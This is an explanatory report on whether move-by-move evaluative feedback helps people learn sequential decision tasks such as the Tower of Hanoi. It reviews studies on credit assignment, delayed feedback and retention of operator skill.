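# How evaluative feedback affects human learning in sequential decisions, and whether it builds lasting operator skill

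## What is evaluative feedback, and why are sequential decisions hard to learn?

Evaluative feedback is information about how good a decision was. A driving instructor gives it by muttering "too fast", and a chess coach by wincing at a move. The learner finds out whether the choice was good or poor, and perhaps by how much, but not necessarily what would have been better. Computers have made this feedback easier to provide, because a program that can work out the best step in a task can also grade whatever step a person takes. It is less clear whether people learn from these grades when each decision affects the next, and whether they keep the skill once the grades stop.

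### Four comments on one bad move

A chess player moves her knight forward on move twelve to attack a bishop. The knight was the only piece guarding her rook, so her opponent takes the rook and wins thirty moves later.

If she gets only outcome feedback, which is information about the final result, she finds out at move forty-two that she has lost. With evaluative feedback, she sees a rating right after move twelve, such as "bad move" or −5 (a rook is worth roughly five pawns). She now knows where the trouble started, but she still has to find the better move herself. Corrective feedback would include that move, as in "you should have castled". Process feedback is about how she chose her move. For example, a coach might point out that she studied her own attack and never checked what her opponent could capture.

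Evaluative feedback depends entirely on the move a chess player chose and gives her little information about the alternatives, whereas corrective feedback identifies the best move, which is the same whatever she played. A chess position commonly has around thirty legal moves. If feedback rules out one, she can learn about the other twenty-nine only by reasoning or by trying them.

Real systems mix the four kinds of feedback. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, built a tutor for a planning game in which people click to uncover hidden rewards before they move. They call their method metacognitive feedback because it concerns the clicks (a stand-in for the person's thinking) rather than the move. They contrast it with "action feedback" such as "You should have gone left", which is called corrective feedback here.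 But their tutor also imposes a delay after a poor click and highlights the clicks that would have been better, so it both grades and corrects. Whether feedback is about the decision or the thinking is separate from whether it grades or corrects.

Researchers on motor skill divide feedback differently, separating knowledge of results, which describes how an attempt turned out, from knowledge of performance, which describes the movements behind it. *Technology-mediated feedback in instrumental music practice, performance, and learning* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) uses this division. It also gives a good reason for drawing such distinctions by citing an earlier synthesis of feedback research, in which the comparison condition did better than the feedback condition in more than a third of the effects. Given that variation, the claim that feedback helps is too coarse to test.

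In machine learning, "evaluative feedback" usually means that a human trainer watches a software agent and grades each action as it happens (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*). This report covers the reverse, in which a program grades a human learner, but the mathematics is the same in both cases.

### States, actions and values

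In a sequential decision task, each choice changes the situation in which the person makes later choices, unlike in a quiz, where a wrong answer to one question leaves the next unchanged. The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward (a number assigned to what happens). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. A chess position almost meets this condition, because how the players reached it matters only for a few facts such as castling rights.

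A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It may be a written procedure or a habit that the person could not put into words. The return G is the total reward from now on, with the discount applied:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Three quantities follow from it, where E stands for the average over whatever chance is involved:

- State value: V^π(s) = E[G], starting in state s and following π.
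- Action value: Q^π(s, a) = E[G], starting in s, taking action a, and following π afterwards.
- Advantage: A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

Suppose a win counts as 1, any other result counts as 0, and there is no discounting. If our player plays as she usually does from the position at move twelve, she wins 60% of the time, so the state value is 0.60. If she makes the knight move and then plays as usual, she wins 35% of the time, so the action value is 0.35. The advantage of the knight move is the difference, −0.25, which means the move lowers her chance of winning by 25 percentage points compared with her usual play.

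All three numbers depend on the policy. A sharp sacrifice may be the best move for a grandmaster but a bad one for a beginner who cannot handle the play that follows. When a program grades a human's move, it normally assumes excellent play afterwards, so the grade measures what the move would be worth to someone better than the learner.

### Who gets the credit?

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), a paper on learning systems with several agents, uses chess to illustrate the central difficulty. The reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss or 0 for a draw arrives only when the game is over. The final move did not win the game by itself, but the result does not show which earlier moves contributed.

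Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier decisions caused a later result. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, posed it in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) treats it as estimating, from limited experience, how much an action influenced an outcome. This is hard partly because results are delayed, but also because different sequences of actions can lead to the same result and many actions make no difference to it. Luck also affects results. A chess player who blunders a rook may still win because her opponent blunders a queen, and outcome feedback then rewards her blunder along with her other moves.

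A result with three possibilities carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of information, less than two yes-or-no answers can provide, and our player has to use it to judge forty-two moves. A good-or-bad mark after every move could supply up to 42 bits.

A learner can also play well without knowing which actions deserve the credit. In their survey, Pignatelli and colleagues describe a small task in which only the first of several choices affects the result. Any policy that gets the first choice right is optimal, so every later action is optimal too, even though none contributes to the result. The advantage shows this difference when measured against a policy that chooses between the two actions by coin flip. With a reward of 1 for success and no discount, the starting state is worth 0.5 and the correct first action is worth 1, so that action has an advantage of +0.5. Every later action has an advantage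 of 0. Pignatelli and colleagues treat the advantage as one of several measures of credit, and they find that the field has no settled mathematical definition of credit.

A grade after each move does much of the credit assignment for the learner. That is appealing, but it is also a reason for suspicion, because working out what went wrong may be part of the skill.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a set of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time, may take only the top disk from a peg, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The goal is to reach a given arrangement, which in the classic version means moving the whole stack to another peg. Gupta, Biswas and Srivastava (2024) used the puzzle in *Fostering human learning in sequential decision-making* to test whether grading each move helps people learn.

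Each disk can sit on any of three pegs, and the rules fix the order of disks on a peg, so four disks give 3⁴ = 81 states and five disks give 3⁵ = 243. Gupta and colleagues write a state with one digit per disk, smallest disk first, to show which peg it is on (0, 1 or 2). The state is 0000 when all four disks are on the left-hand peg and 1000 when only the smallest has moved to the middle peg.

The puzzle can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each state and a line for each legal move. With four disks, the graph is a large triangle made of three smaller ones. Each smaller triangle contains the 27 states that share one position of the largest disk, so moving within it is like solving a three-disk puzzle. These triangles divide in the same way, down to groups of three states that differ only in the position of the smallest disk.

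Only one line joins any two of the three triangles. The largest disk can move only when nothing sits on top of it and the peg it is going to is empty, which forces the three smaller disks into a stack on the remaining peg. To get from 0000 to any state with the largest disk on peg 2, the shortest route runs through the step 1110 → 1112. For peg 1 the step is 2220 → 2221. These are the bottlenecks, and a player who sees that the first job is to reach one of them has understood most of the puzzle. (From other starting positions the best route can be less tidy. Romik (2008), in *Shortest paths in the Tower of Hanoi graph and finite automata*, gives a method for deciding whether the largest disk should move once or twice.)

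The same structure gives the length of the classic solution, which moves n − 1 disks out of the way, then the largest disk, then the n − 1 back on top of it. *The Tower of Hanoi* (2025), a mathematical treatment of the puzzle, gives the number of moves as T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1, so four disks need 15 moves and five need 31.

To turn distances into values, Gupta and colleagues set the reward at 1 for the target state and 0 for every other state. If the puzzle ends on arrival, the value of a state under perfect play is γ^d, where d is the smallest number of moves left. Take 2222 as the goal and, for illustration, γ = 0.9:

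| Move | Moves left | Value | Change in value | Advantage under perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 → 1000 (good) | 15 → 14 | 0.206 → 0.229 | +0.023 | 0 |
| 1000 → 0000 (bad) | 14 → 15 | 0.229 → 0.206 | −0.023 | −0.043 |
| 0000 → 2000 (sideways) | 15 → 15 | 0.206 → 0.206 | 0 | −0.021 |

In the experiment, a rise in value produced the message "good move" with +2, and a fall produced "bad move" with −2. Those definitions do not cover the sideways move, which leaves the value unchanged. It still uses up a move without bringing the player nearer the goal, a loss that shows up in the advantage but not in the change in value. The good move has an advantage of zero because a perfect player would also have made it. The two measures can therefore score the same move differently, and the designer of a feedback system has to choose one.

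Two features make it easier for evaluative feedback to work in this puzzle than in most tasks. First, the grades are exact because a computer can search all 81 states, whereas a chess program's grade is an estimate. Second, the player has only three possible moves in most states and two in the corners. No move can shorten the route by more than one step, so a move graded "good" is already the best available, and a grade of "bad" leaves at most two alternatives. Evaluative feedback here is therefore close to corrective feedback, and success with the puzzle may not carry over to a task with thirty options at every turn.

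### Doing well in practice and having learned

A player can undo any move in the Tower of Hanoi, so someone who doesn't understand the puzzle's structure could move at random, take back whatever the program marks as bad, and eventually finish. Without the marks, that person would be no better at the puzzle than when they started.

Practice performance is how well a person does while training, with any feedback or help present. Retention is how well they do on the trained task after a delay, without the feedback. Transfer is how well they do on a related task they did not train on. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a report on training adults in practical skills, illustrates the difference with a worker who learns to repair a type of pump in a nuclear power plant. The first real repair may come months later, on a somewhat different pump, in hot conditions. The people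 who ran the course have usually seen only practice performance.

The delay matters because some effects of practice are temporary. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles in physiotherapy* describes the usual practice of waiting a few hours or days before the retention test so that these effects can fade. A transfer test does not require a delay. For example, giving people five-disk puzzles immediately after they train on four-disk puzzles tests transfer, but it cannot show whether what they learned lasts.

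Here are invented scores for two groups, as the percentage of puzzles solved:

| | Practice, four disks | One week later, four disks, no feedback | One week later, five disks, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded after every move | 90 | 60 | 40 |
| No grades | 65 | 70 | 50 |

On these numbers, choosing grades because of the first column would be a mistake. The ungraded group can score higher later than in practice because its practice average includes its early mistakes. Such reversals do occur. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews the distinction between learning and performance, and the National Research Council found that cramming practice together usually gives better results during training but much worse results later. The evidence on feedback is less settled. Zhang and Liu note that feedback can improve practice performance while leaving retention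 unchanged or lower, but also that meta-analyses have not confirmed a reliable benefit from giving less of it.

An operator is a person who runs, monitors or can take over from an automated system. Operators may need their skills long after training, on a fault that no exercise covered, with nobody grading each step. High scores on a simulator that grades each step measure performance during practice, so they don't show whether the operator could cope alone.

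## How well do people learn when they see only the outcome?

An operator working alone still sees the outcome, and people do learn from that. A newcomer to a large office building knows her way around after a week, without anyone grading her turns. Psychologists have proposed several ways the outcome of a sequence could improve the choices that led to it. The proposed mechanisms differ in how quickly they improve the earliest choice, which affects how much a grade on each move could add.

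### From the prize back to the first door

Imagine three rooms in a row, each with two doors. In rooms 1 and 2, the correct door leads to the next room. In room 3, it leads to the only reward, a prize worth 1. A learner who knows none of this happens to pick the correct door each time.

In temporal-difference learning, the learner keeps an estimate Q of what each choice is worth and corrects it after every step by comparing it with what comes next. The correction depends on the prediction error, δ:

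δ = r + γQ(next) − Q(now)

Here r is the reward just received, Q(now) is the estimate for the choice just made, and Q(next) is the estimate for the best choice in the new situation. The learner then adds αδ to Q(now), where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1.

In this example, α = 0.5, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and all estimates start at zero. On the first run, the estimates for the doors in rooms 1 and 2 stay at zero because those doors lead to rooms still valued at zero. Only the door in room 3 produces an error, and its estimate rises to 0.5. On the second run, the door in room 2 leads to a room now valued at 0.5, so its estimate rises to 0.25. The estimate for the door in room 1 doesn't rise until the third run.

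An eligibility trace, which is a fading record of recent choices, removes this wait by giving each choice a share of any later prediction error. A choice's trace starts at 1 when the learner makes the choice and is multiplied by γλ at each later step. With λ = 0.8, the traces for the three doors are 0.64, 0.8 and 1 when the prize arrives. Each door's estimate rises by α × δ × trace, which is 0.32 for the door in room 1 after a single success.

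| Estimates after | Room 1, no trace | Room 2, no trace | Room 3, no trace | Room 1, trace | Room 2, trace | Room 3, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Run 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Run 3 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The trace is fast because it assigns credit to choices by how recent they are, whether or not they affected the outcome. If the learner had left room 2 and come back, that detour would have gained value too.

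A learner who plans with a mental model remembers where each door leads. After one visit to the prize, she can reason backwards from room 3 to room 1, and if somebody locks a door, she can change her route without relearning anything. But she has to hold the map in her head and do the reasoning.

Instance-based learning, a theory of how people decide from experience, replaces the running estimate with a store of remembered cases. Each case holds a situation, an action and an outcome. In the version that Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez (2023), in *Credit Assignment*, used, cases come to mind more easily if they are recent or frequent, with some random noise. The value of an option is the average of its remembered outcomes x, weighted by the probability p of retrieving each one:

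V = Σ pᵢxᵢ

Suppose a door gave a reward of 0.8 four time steps ago and 0.2 one step ago. With the default settings and no noise, the retrieval probabilities are about 12% and 88%, so V is about 0.27. This is below the plain average of 0.5 because the more recent reward gets more weight.

The theory had no rule for what to store when the outcome comes only at the end, so Nguyen and colleagues tried several. The simplest, equal credit, gives every choice in the sequence the full value of the final outcome. After one run, all three doors and any detour would enter memory with a value of 1.

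### One reward, two steps later

After one success, a temporal-difference learner without an eligibility trace should know what to do in room 3 but not in room 2. *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making* (Lehmann, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tested this prediction on people. Participants pressed one of two buttons to move between situations, each identified by a picture, a sound or a position on the screen. On the first run, any three presses led to the goal. The program then fixed those presses as the correct ones, so everyone began with exactly one success. The second run took participants back to a situation one or two steps from the goal.

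Two steps from the goal, people pressed the successful button again 85% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a control version with ten participants and no reward between the two visits, the figure was 56%, which is not reliably different from chance, so a tendency to repeat choices does not alone explain the result.

This rules out temporal-difference learning without a trace as a full account, but it does not show that people use a trace, because someone who remembered the run and reasoned backwards would do just as well. When Lehmann and colleagues fitted eight algorithms to people's choices over seven runs, the four that keep a record of recent choices fitted the choices better than the two that use a model of the task. The experiment could not distinguish a fading trace from similar mechanisms, such as replaying the whole sequence in memory afterwards.

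The fitted trace faded with a time constant of about 10 seconds, which covered two or three decisions at the pace of the experiment. If it fades with time, less than 1% is left after a minute. Tartaglia, Clarke and Herzog (2017), in *What to Choose Next?*, found that it fades with the number of decisions instead. Lehmann and colleagues could not check this because they did not vary the pace systematically. Fading by decision would help someone who makes a few slow decisions, but not the chess player who lost her rook on move twelve. In the picture version of the task, the best-fitting λ was 0.81, and at that rate a choice made thirty moves earlier keeps about 0.2% of its trace. Estimates from a three-step task may not apply over thirty moves, but they suggest that anything she learns about move twelve from losing on move forty-two comes from remembering the game and thinking about it.

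Other events can also come between a choice and its result. In *A State-Transition-Free Delayed-Feedback Task Elicits Heterogeneous Human Responses* (Hirata, Sato and colleagues, 2025), the reward for one choice came only during a later trial, and the options in that trial did not affect it. People differed in how they responded.

### Which choice do people learn first?

Learning curves should differ between people who remember whole sequences and people who learn values slowly. A temporal-difference learner masters the last choice first, because value spreads backwards from the reward, whereas someone who remembers whole sequences can learn the most important choice first.

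In *Solving the Credit Assignment Problem*, Fu and Anderson gave 48 people 200 attempts at a task with two choices. In room 1, they chose between two colours, such as red and blue. Red had an 80% chance of leading to room 2 and otherwise led to room 3, and blue did the reverse. They then chose between yellow and green, which led to an exit or a dead end. Green had a 40% chance of leading to the exit in both rooms. Yellow had a 60% chance in room 2 and a 20% chance in room 3, so yellow was better in room 2 and green in room 3.

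Luck plays a large part in this task. Someone who always makes the better choice reaches the exit 56% of the time, and someone who chooses at random does so 40% of the time, so people can learn very little about either choice from a single result.

Half the participants also had to listen to a stream of digits and press a key whenever a digit matched the one two places earlier. This task ties up the memory they would need to track their choices. Half of each group saw a distinctive object in each of rooms 2 and 3, such as a computer or a telephone, while the two rooms looked alike to everyone else.

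Afterwards, 16 of the 24 people without the digit task could write down the better colour in every room, compared with 3 of the 24 with it. Those who could had learned the first choice faster than the second. Among those who could not, people who saw objects learned the second choice faster, as temporal-difference learning predicts, and most could not say what they had learned. People who saw no objects and were unaware of the pattern stayed at chance for all 200 attempts. They could not tell which room they were in, and yellow was right in one room and wrong in the other.

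Grouping people by what they could report afterwards gives weaker evidence than grouping them by task, and the digit task alone had no significant effect on how often people chose the better colours. But Fu and Anderson (2008), in *Dual Learning Processes in Interactive Skill Acquisition*, describe the same reversal between the two task conditions. People learned the choices nearest the feedback faster when they had a second task, and the earlier choices faster when they did not. Fu and Anderson conclude that both kinds of learning happen during training, and that attention affects which one guides the response.

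If value does pass back from outcomes to earlier situations, a situation that usually ends badly should start to feel bad in itself. Walsh and Anderson (2011), in *Learning from delayed feedback*, looked for this in brain recordings from 13 students, who each did 800 trials. On each trial they chose between two letters, saw a shape, and chose between two more letters. The right second letter won 80% of the time after the promising shape and 20% of the time after the unpromising one. The right first letter led to each shape equally often, while the wrong one always led to the unpromising shape.

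About a quarter of a second after a loss, the voltage at the front of the scalp dips, and the dip is larger when the loss is a surprise. A similar dip followed the unpromising shape, before the trial's outcome, but it was clear only in the second half of each block, after people had had time to learn what the shape meant. The sample was small, and the effect was marginal when Walsh and Anderson combined three recording sites, but it fits the idea that people learn to value situations by what they lead to. Walsh and Anderson also found signs of a trace. Adding one to the learning models improved the fit for 11 of the 13 students, mainly because models without one learned the first choice too slowly.

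People can therefore create something like their own evaluative feedback. Once a learner knows that a situation is bad, she can infer on reaching it that her last choice was probably poor, well before she sees the final result. This works only if she can recognise the situation and has visited it often enough to know how good or bad it is. The students had 800 trials with two choices each and were told in advance that the first choice affected the shape, yet they picked the right first letter only 81% of the time on average.

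### Settling for the nearest target

Longer sequences bring another problem, because learners see results only for the routes they try. Nguyen and colleagues had people move around an 11 × 11 grid with four hidden targets of different values. People lost one point for every step and five for hitting an obstacle, and each run ended when they reached a target or had taken 31 steps. Each person played the same grid 40 times. The best target was one step further away than the nearest inferior one in easy grids and four steps further in hard grids, where there was often an obstacle on the way.

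About 200 people saw the grid as they played. In a second experiment, a similar number saw only their current cell, its coordinates, the number of steps taken and the last cost or reward, which is roughly the information the computer models had. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the best target and the percentage that reached it by a shortest path.

| | Easy: best target | Easy: shortest path | Hard: best target | Hard: shortest path |
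|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, grid visible | 71 | 66 | 48 | 43 |
| People, one cell visible | 63 | 55 | 24 | 17 |
| Instance model, equal credit | 80 | 14 | 73 | 37 |
| Instance model, temporal-difference credit | 68 | 49 | 62 | 44 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that equal credit matches people best, and that beginners may credit every step alike once they see how a run ended. Their evidence comes from the early runs, in which people quickly reached some target while the temporal-difference models wandered and often found none. The averages don't support the conclusion very well. In easy grids, the equal-credit model found the best target but took a shortest path on only 14% of runs, compared with 66% for people who could see the grid. The temporal-difference model was closer to these people on both measures. People also brought habits from elsewhere, such as walking in a straight line,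 that none of the models had.

In hard grids with one cell visible, people took the nearest inferior target on 30% of runs, compared with 6% for the temporal-difference models. People also covered less of the grid early on. The models' extra exploration was inefficient at first, but it helped them overtake people later in the hard grids. A person who had found a target worth 20 points could collect it repeatedly, and she could not tell from her score that another target was worth 50. Better credit assignment would not have helped her, because she had never made the choices that led to the better target.

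### Working memory and habit

All of this assumes that people learn values from rewards. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, argues that they may not in one well-studied kind of task. She reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants, who learned which of three keys went with each picture in a set of two to six. After every key press, they saw whether it was correct.

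Her test examines which mistakes people make. Each picture has two wrong keys, and someone who learns from negative feedback should avoid the one that has already failed more often. People did this with small sets of pictures. In four of the five datasets with sets of six pictures, they seemed insensitive to their past errors. In two datasets, when people made mistakes late in learning with large sets, they pressed the wrong key they had already pressed more often.

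Models that combined working memory with value learning could not reproduce this pattern. The best-fitting model combined working memory, which is fast but holds little and forgets quickly, with a slow habit process that strengthens whatever a person does, right or wrong. For example, if a wrong response has a strength of 0.3 and the learning rate is 0.1, the simplest value-learning rule lowers the strength to 0.27 because the reward was 0, while the simplest habit rule raises it to 0.37.

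The habit process learns nothing useful on its own, but working memory guides people towards correct responses, and the habit process strengthens those responses as people repeat them. Collins showed in simulations that the combination can look just like value learning, which may be why researchers missed it in earlier studies. The result also held in a version of the experiment with 34 participants in which the feedback was sometimes wrong.

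None of these tasks is sequential, because the key a person pressed did not affect which picture came next. Feedback was also immediate, so people never had to link an outcome to a much earlier key press. Collins allows that other designs might reveal value learning.

Her account can explain some of the sequential results anyway. In the experiment by Lehmann and colleagues, people had to remember only a few button presses, which working memory could handle. Habit alone cannot explain the result, because people reliably repeated their choices only after a reward. The unaware learners in Fu and Anderson are harder for her account to explain. The digit task occupied much of their working memory, yet they still came to prefer the better colours when the rooms looked different. Either they had some working memory left over or they learned from the results through a slower process.

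The finding also matters for grades, because "correct" or "incorrect" after every key press is evaluative feedback. People were told immediately whether each choice was right, but they kept repeating their mistakes when there was too much to remember.

### Orders that have not arrived yet

In management and control tasks, the situation keeps changing while a person waits for results. The best-known example is the beer distribution game, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill incoming orders and place their own with the next supplier up the chain. Deliveries take weeks. Unsold stock costs 50 cents a case per week, and unfilled orders cost a dollar. Customer demand changes only once, rising from four cases a week to eight in the fifth week.

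John Sterman, a management researcher at MIT, analysed a set of these games in 1989. A single increase in demand led to shortages, then a surge in orders, then huge surpluses, and the swings grew larger further up the chain. Teams' costs averaged about ten times those of a sensible ordering rule. Players paid too little attention to the beer they had ordered but not yet received. For example, suppose a wholesaler is 12 cases short and deliveries take four weeks. If she orders an extra 12 each week because the shelf still looks empty, 48 extra cases arrive to fill a gap of 12. Afterwards, most players blamed the customers, believing that demand had gone up and down.

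People learn so little from the result because it comes weeks after the decisions that caused it, and those decisions looked sensible at the time. By the time the surplus arrives, the wholesaler has already cut her orders. Her most recent decisions were therefore reasonable, but a trace would assign them most of the blame.

In research on dynamic decisions, feedback delay is the time between a decision and its visible result. Nguyen and colleagues trace the term to the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer. In his firefighting simulations, participants played a fire chief who sends units to a spreading forest fire and relies on their reports. When the reports arrived late, participants lost more ground to the fire. They could have compensated by letting the units act on what they saw for themselves, but they generally didn't delegate more when reports were slow, and they kept treating old reports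 as current.

Practice helps only partly. Mark Paich and Sterman tested this in 1993 with a simulated market in which people set prices and production capacity for a new product over several rounds. Average profits rose with experience. But relative to what was achievable, delays and knock-on effects reduced profits as much as they had at the start, and decision rules fitted to people's choices suggested that they had adjusted their habits without understanding the system. These sessions are short and mostly involve students. Years in a real job might teach more, though a real job also has longer delays and fewer repetitions.

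### What an added evaluation would have to supply

A grade would have to reach the learner while she can still connect it to the decision. A computer can respond at once, so the timing is easier to get right than the choice of what the grade should measure.

In the beer game, a grader that looked only at the wholesaler's shelf would approve her third extra order, because the shelf is still empty. To mark that order as bad, it would have to count the 24 cases already on the way and predict what the other players will do. Useful grades therefore depend on a good model of the system, which is simple to build for the Tower of Hanoi but much harder for a supply chain or a fire. The wholesaler would also have to believe the bad mark while her shelf is still empty.

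In the grid task, people who settled for the nearest target got a positive score every time. To show them that a better route existed, a grade would have to compare their route with the best one available.

Grades do not help much if the learner cannot tell situations apart. In the version of the colour task where rooms 2 and 3 looked alike, an accurate grader would call yellow good on some trials and bad on others, which would seem random to someone who had lost track of the first choice. An object that showed her which room she was in might help her more than any number of grades. Maulhardt, Solway and Charpentier (2026), in *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards*, found that the amount of information people get with a delayed reward affects the strategy they use to learn from it, so the information given with a grade may matter too.

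If Collins is right about habit, a bad mark also has to change what the person does next before she forgets the mark. Otherwise she may repeat the poor choice, and each repetition would strengthen the habit.

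## Does move-by-move feedback help people learn a puzzle?

If grades help people learn any sequential task, they should help with the Tower of Hanoi, where each move can be graded exactly and immediately. Gupta and colleagues found that people solved far more puzzles when a program graded each move, and that these people also did better immediately afterwards on a harder version without grades. The second finding is more relevant to learning, but the published statistics overstate its certainty.

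### Five groups and fifteen puzzles

In July 2023, Gupta and colleagues recruited 238 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Participants received $6 plus a performance bonus of up to $4. The researchers excluded 78 people who said they had tried the puzzle before. The main comparison uses 100 of the remaining 160, in five groups of 20. The other 60 joined three of the groups later, to provide more data for modelling how people respond to feedback.

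Everyone attempted ten four-disk puzzles and then five five-disk puzzles. All the disks started on the left-hand peg, and the target was a random arrangement with the largest disk on one of the other pegs. Because the target kept changing, nobody could succeed by memorising a single sequence of moves. The groups differed only in what they saw during the four-disk puzzles:

- **No feedback:** only the puzzle, the target and the score.
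- **Numeric feedback:** a grade after every move.
- **Optional feedback:** a button that showed the grade for the last move, at a cost of one point.
- **Sub-goal:** an intermediate arrangement to reach first, which was one of the puzzle's two bottlenecks (1110 or 2220).
- **Sub-goal plus numeric feedback:** both the intermediate arrangement and a grade after every move.

The grades were "good move +2" for a move that brought the player one move closer to the target and "bad move −2" for a move that took her one move further away. The program calculated the values behind these grades using value iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method that repeatedly updates each arrangement's value from the best arrangement one move away, until the values settle.

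### The move limit and the score

Players could use up to 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest solution, rounded up. The shortest solutions to the four-disk puzzles take 8 to 15 moves, so the limits ranged from 12 to 23. For five disks, the shortest solutions take 16 to 31 moves, and the limits ranged from 24 to 47. A step in the wrong direction uses two moves, one to make it and one to undo it, so a player with a 15-move puzzle could take four such steps and still finish within the limit.

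A limit of 23 moves is strict for a beginner. In *Different delayed consequences of attaining a plateau phase* (Lowenscuss-Erlich, Karni and colleagues, 2024), 20 students solved the 15-move puzzle once with no limit and took 28 moves on average. A typical first attempt would therefore have failed under the limit.

Participants earned 10 points for solving a puzzle, plus 10 for each unused move, and nothing if they didn't solve it. A perfect solution to a 15-move puzzle was worth 90 points. Reaching a sub-goal added 5 points. In the two groups with numeric feedback, the +2s and −2s also counted towards the score.

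The points from the grades add up to the same total however a player solves the puzzle. Each good move brings her one move closer to the solution and each bad move takes her one move further away, so when she finishes, the good moves outnumber the bad ones by exactly the starting distance. On a 15-move puzzle, the total is 30 points. The grades therefore did not reward a different kind of solution, but they made the score change during play, which may have kept people more interested.

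To compare the groups fairly, Gupta and colleagues left out these extra points and used a percentage:

100 × (moves allowed − moves used + 1) / (moves allowed − shortest solution + 1)

For example, solving a 15-move puzzle in 17 moves scores 100 × 7/9, or about 78%.

### How many puzzles people solved

Each training figure below covers 200 puzzles, and each transfer figure covers 100.

| Group | Training: four disks (% solved) | Transfer: five disks, no feedback (% solved) |
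|---|---|---|
| Sub-goal plus numeric feedback | 94 | 54 |
| Numeric feedback | 91.5 | 41 |
| Optional feedback | 62 | 35 |
| No feedback | 58 | 28 |
| Sub-goal | 52.5 | 22 |

During training, people who received numeric feedback solved about nine in ten puzzles, while those without it solved about six in ten. The feedback group's scores also rose from puzzle to puzzle, but the no-feedback group did not improve consistently. On the five-disk puzzles, the advantage of numeric feedback over no feedback fell from 33.5 percentage points to 13. The advantage for the group that also had sub-goals fell from 36 points to 26.

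The median scores for solved puzzles were similar in all five groups. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that people perform consistently once they have learned the puzzle. But the move limit allows little difference between these scores, because people who play inefficiently run out of moves and their attempts count as failures.

### Solving the puzzle without a plan

The training scores are weak evidence of understanding, because a player can reach the target by following the grades, without planning ahead. On a shortest route, the smallest disk moves every other turn. On the turns in between, only one legal move doesn't involve the smallest disk, so the player's only real decision is which of two pegs to move the smallest disk to.

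Suppose she guesses and picks the wrong peg. The program does not show "good move", and she can move the disk to the remaining peg on her next turn, so the mistake adds one move. A 15-move puzzle has eight of these decisions, so if she guesses wrong every time, she finishes in 23 moves, which is the limit. The same is true of the other targets, because she makes a decision on every other turn and the limit allows extra moves equal to half the length of the shortest route.

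Anyone who realises that moving the same disk twice in a row is usually a waste can therefore solve every graded puzzle without knowing where the route leads. Without grades, they would have to guess and would not find out when they were wrong. Gupta and colleagues raise a similar concern that people who only try to collect good grades may struggle when the grades stop.

Nobody saw grades on the five-disk puzzles, so people could not have relied on grades to solve them. The transfer results are therefore much better evidence of learning than the training results, even though the differences are smaller.

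### Why few people paid for a grade

The optional-feedback group performed much like the group without feedback. Gupta and colleagues report that people wanted to avoid the penalty for requesting a grade, so they seldom asked for one. This was a poor choice in terms of points, because they lost 1 point for each grade and 10 for each extra move. A request was therefore worth making if it had more than a one-in-ten chance of saving a move. Checking all eight decisions in a 15-move puzzle would have used 8 of a possible 90 points.

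People may have had other reasons not to ask. Someone who thinks her last move was good has no reason to check it, even though a check would help her most. The penalty for asking was also certain and immediate, while the harm from a wrong move only became clear later. The result shows what happened when people had to ask for grades and accept a penalty for them. Because they rarely asked, it provides little evidence about how well people learn from grades they request.

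Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied the price of help in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. People used a list of clues to put six objects in order, and some could pay to see where one object belonged, which is corrective feedback. Of the 82 people who had this option, 33 never used it. People made an average of about 6.7 requests at the lower price and 3.3 at the higher price, though the difference was only weakly significant. On later puzzles without help, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, while people who had never had help took 92. Lowering the price therefore may not solve the problem, at least when the help gives away part of the answer.

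The amount of help may matter too. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, used the same kind of puzzle and let people see the position of either one object or three. Once the help was removed, people who had been able to see one object placed fewer objects correctly per minute than people who had never had help, though this difference was also weak (p = 0.08). People who had been able to see three did about as well as those who had never had help.

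Chess learners may ask for help too often. *Research platform overview*, a page by Stefanos Poulidis, describes a 12-week experiment with more than 200 chess-club students. Everyone received the same automatic tips, and one group could also request help that revealed the solution. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, the students who could request help improved by 30%, while those with only the automatic tips improved by 64%. A grade does not reveal the solution, so people might use it differently. Still, this result and the Tower of Hanoi result suggest that learners are not good at deciding when they need help.

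### Why sub-goals alone did not help

The sub-goal was a bottleneck, so players could head for it without taking a detour. Yet people whose only extra information was the sub-goal solved slightly fewer puzzles than people who saw nothing extra. Gupta and colleagues suggest that having two targets confused these players, but did not test this.

A simpler explanation is that showing people the sub-goal doesn't show them how to reach it. The sub-goal is seven moves from the start, and reaching it means moving a stack of three disks to another peg, which is the classic three-disk puzzle. Someone who couldn't do that gained little from seeing the sub-goal. The five extra points were also worth only half a move.

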